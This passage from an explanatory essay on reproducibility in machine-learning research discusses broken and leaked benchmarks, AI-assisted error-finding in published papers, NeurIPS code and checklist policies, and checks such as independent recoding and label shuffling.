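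The best model passed 587 of the 731 problems, or 80.3%. If 249 were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those passes could be due to lenient tests, and others to lucky guesses or remembered solutions. Some faults lower the score and others raise it, so adding or subtracting 30% would not correct it.

Data leakage also affects medical AI benchmarks. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that 92.3% of the cases in a benchmark of tissue images overlapped with one model's training data. Another model scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher on leaked questions than on clean ones. The evidence that leakage caused this difference is weaker than the evidence of overlap. On microscopy questions, the model scored 71.8% on 78 leaked questions and 64.3% on 14 clean ones, so one more correct answer on the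 clean questions would have almost closed the gap.

### Errors in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. They told it to report only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text, and used a second GPT-5 reviewer to remove false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, more than half of them in the mathematics.

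People checked 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 83%. The system also found 60% of the 90 mistakes the researchers had planted in their own papers. If those rates applied everywhere, the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes (4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60). This estimate is rough because the planted mistakes were in only five papers and may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones.

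Most of the flagged mistakes were minor, but about 27% of the papers had at least one mistake that might affect the results or how readers interpret them. This is close to the share of economics and political science papers in which the Institute for Replication found coding errors, but the two figures measure different things because GPT-5 read the articles and not the code. It would have missed the leakage in the civil-war papers, for example. To get a comparable estimate for machine learning, teams would have to read the code behind a broad sample of papers.

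The number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer files could explain part of the increase, since NeurIPS began requiring authors to include their appendices during that period. But Bianchi and colleagues also found an increase when they checked only the first ten pages.

### The field's own rules

NeurIPS introduced three measures in 2019: a code policy, a checklist and a challenge to reproduce accepted papers. Under the policy, the conference expected code for papers with new algorithms but did not require it. The share of accepted papers with code rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4%. Sharing code was already becoming more common, so the policy may not explain all of the increase.

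Reviewers reported that authors had provided code in 5,298 cases. They looked at it in 2,255 of these and found it useful in 1,315. That is more than most economics referees can do, although looking at a program is much easier than checking it.

Authors used the checklist to report whether they had described their data, settings and statistics. Only 34% of reviewers said the answers helped them evaluate a paper. In 36% of submissions, authors answered that error bars did not apply, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. A checklist can reveal such gaps, but someone has to follow up on the answers to fix them.

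In the reproducibility challenge, volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers and submitted 84 reports for review, equal to about 6% of the roughly 1,420 accepted papers. Many participants were students doing a course project, as Thomas Herndon was when he checked the debt paper. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge having no conclusive evidence that the three measures improved the quality of papers.

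Later proposals deal with leakage more directly. Kapoor and Narayanan designed a 21-question form on which authors explain why their results are free of leakage. They report that it would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers, but this was an easy test because they had already found those errors. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on the *reforms* (2023) checklist, which has 32 questions and also covers other problems. Authors who misunderstand leakage can give wrong answers on either form, and a reviewer needs the code to detect them.

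Conferences are also bad at correcting published papers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the largest ones generally have no process for attaching a correction or forcing a retraction. They describe a researcher who discovered that a new training method had beaten a poorly tuned baseline, but who reported it only on Twitter because he or she thought nobody would value a paper about it. In another case, OpenAI researchers published an upper bound as an exact formula, and others used it in later work. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a peer-reviewed conference track for refutations and critiques, in which the original authors could take part. Economics journals already print such comments but receive few, and a new track could face the same shortage unless it also rewarded checks that find nothing wrong.

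### When AI agents do the research

AI agents now run machine-learning experiments themselves. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a 2026 test that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers in training, whereas models had seen answers to SWE-bench Verified.

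The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Working code is therefore no better a sign of sound research when an agent writes it than when a person does. With agents, however, a checker can record every experiment and compare the record with the write-up. Human researchers seldom record the analyses they abandoned.

### Publishing the code

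The strongest lesson from economics is that outsiders can't find silent errors without the code. They found Moretti's sorting mistake and the leakage in the civil-war papers because the authors had shared their files.

Publishing a machine-learning test can ruin it, a problem that economics mostly lacks. Companies train models on text from the internet, which may include the test's problems and solutions. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. But outsiders can't audit a private test for wrong answers, and OpenAI needed several rounds of review to find the faults in public ones. A reasonable compromise would be to let independent auditors see the private problems and to publish them once a newer test has replaced them.

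Closed models also make results harder to check. A company may not disclose what data it trained a model on, so nobody can rule out that the data included the test. The company can also change or withdraw the model after a paper appears. Researchers who study closed models can still publish their questions, the model's answers and their scoring code, which lets readers check everything except the model.

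### Running it before acceptance

Conferences could have someone run the code before they publish a paper, as the American Economic Association does, but large conferences would have thousands of papers to check. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. If it accepted about 21%, as in 2019, and each package took 13 hours, as at *Management Science*, the checks would take about 74,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 40 people. Conference reviewers also have only a few weeks, whereas economics papers often go through years of revision. AI agents could do much of the checking, as they already do for political science packages.

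Computing cost is harder to overcome, since few outsiders can afford to retrain a very large model. But authors can supply the trained model, and running it on the test set costs far less than training it. Such a run would confirm the scores in the paper, but it wouldn't show that the training worked as described.

Because training involves randomness, a retrained model may not match the published score exactly. Researchers could report the range of scores from several random seeds, and checkers could then see whether a new run falls within it. A score far outside the range would suggest a mistake or a lucky choice of seed.

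### Recoding the evaluation

Re-running a program that has data leakage reproduces the leakage, so recoding the analysis independently is the more valuable check in machine learning too. A second programmer who split the coin-flip data before choosing features would get 50% accuracy instead of the paper's reported 76%, and would look for the cause.

Papers often leave out details that a second programmer needs. Pineau and colleagues cite a study of 255 papers in which 63.5% of results replicated. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Missing details probably explain part of the gap, though authors with solid results may also have been more willing to help.

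Recoding a large training run is expensive, but the code that splits the data and calculates the score is usually short. Conferences could ask for an independently written version of that code, along with the model's prediction for every test example. A second programmer could find scoring bugs and copied rows without retraining anything. Checking for leakage in feature selection would still require the earlier steps.

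### Testing on known answers

This lesson is easier to apply in machine learning than in economics. An economist never learns the true effect of a training grant, but a researcher who predicts bankruptcies can wait to see which firms fail. New data from another place, like Hornaday and colleagues' Detroit sample, also provide a test set that could not have leaked into the original program.

Researchers can also shuffle the labels and run the whole program again. Shuffled labels leave nothing to learn, so accuracy well above chance means there is a leak. One such run would expose the mistake in the coin-flip example. It would miss a leaking feature such as blood-pressure drugs, because shuffling breaks the link between the feature and the label. It can also miss copied rows if each copy gets a different shuffled label.

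When hundreds of teams try ideas on the same benchmark test set and publish the ones that work, the field as a whole is choosing models by their test scores, which was one of the most harmful mistakes in Roth's experiments. Competitions reduce this risk by keeping the test answers secret until the end. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this approach for scientific prediction where possible, but warn that it can lead researchers to care about one accuracy figure and little else.

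### Checking the welcome results

A machine-learning paper benefits both from a high score for its own method and from a low score for the baseline. Researchers who debug only their own method will leave the baseline's bugs in place. They could avoid this by deciding in advance how many runs to do and how long to spend tuning each method's settings, with the same limits for both.

Machine-learning researchers can't inspect every line of code, so they should start where a leak would do the most harm. If a complex model beats a simple one by a wide margin on a small dataset, they should check for leakage before they look for an explanation. The four civil-war papers all reported such an advantage, and checking for leakage would have taken little time compared with the years in which other researchers took the results seriously.
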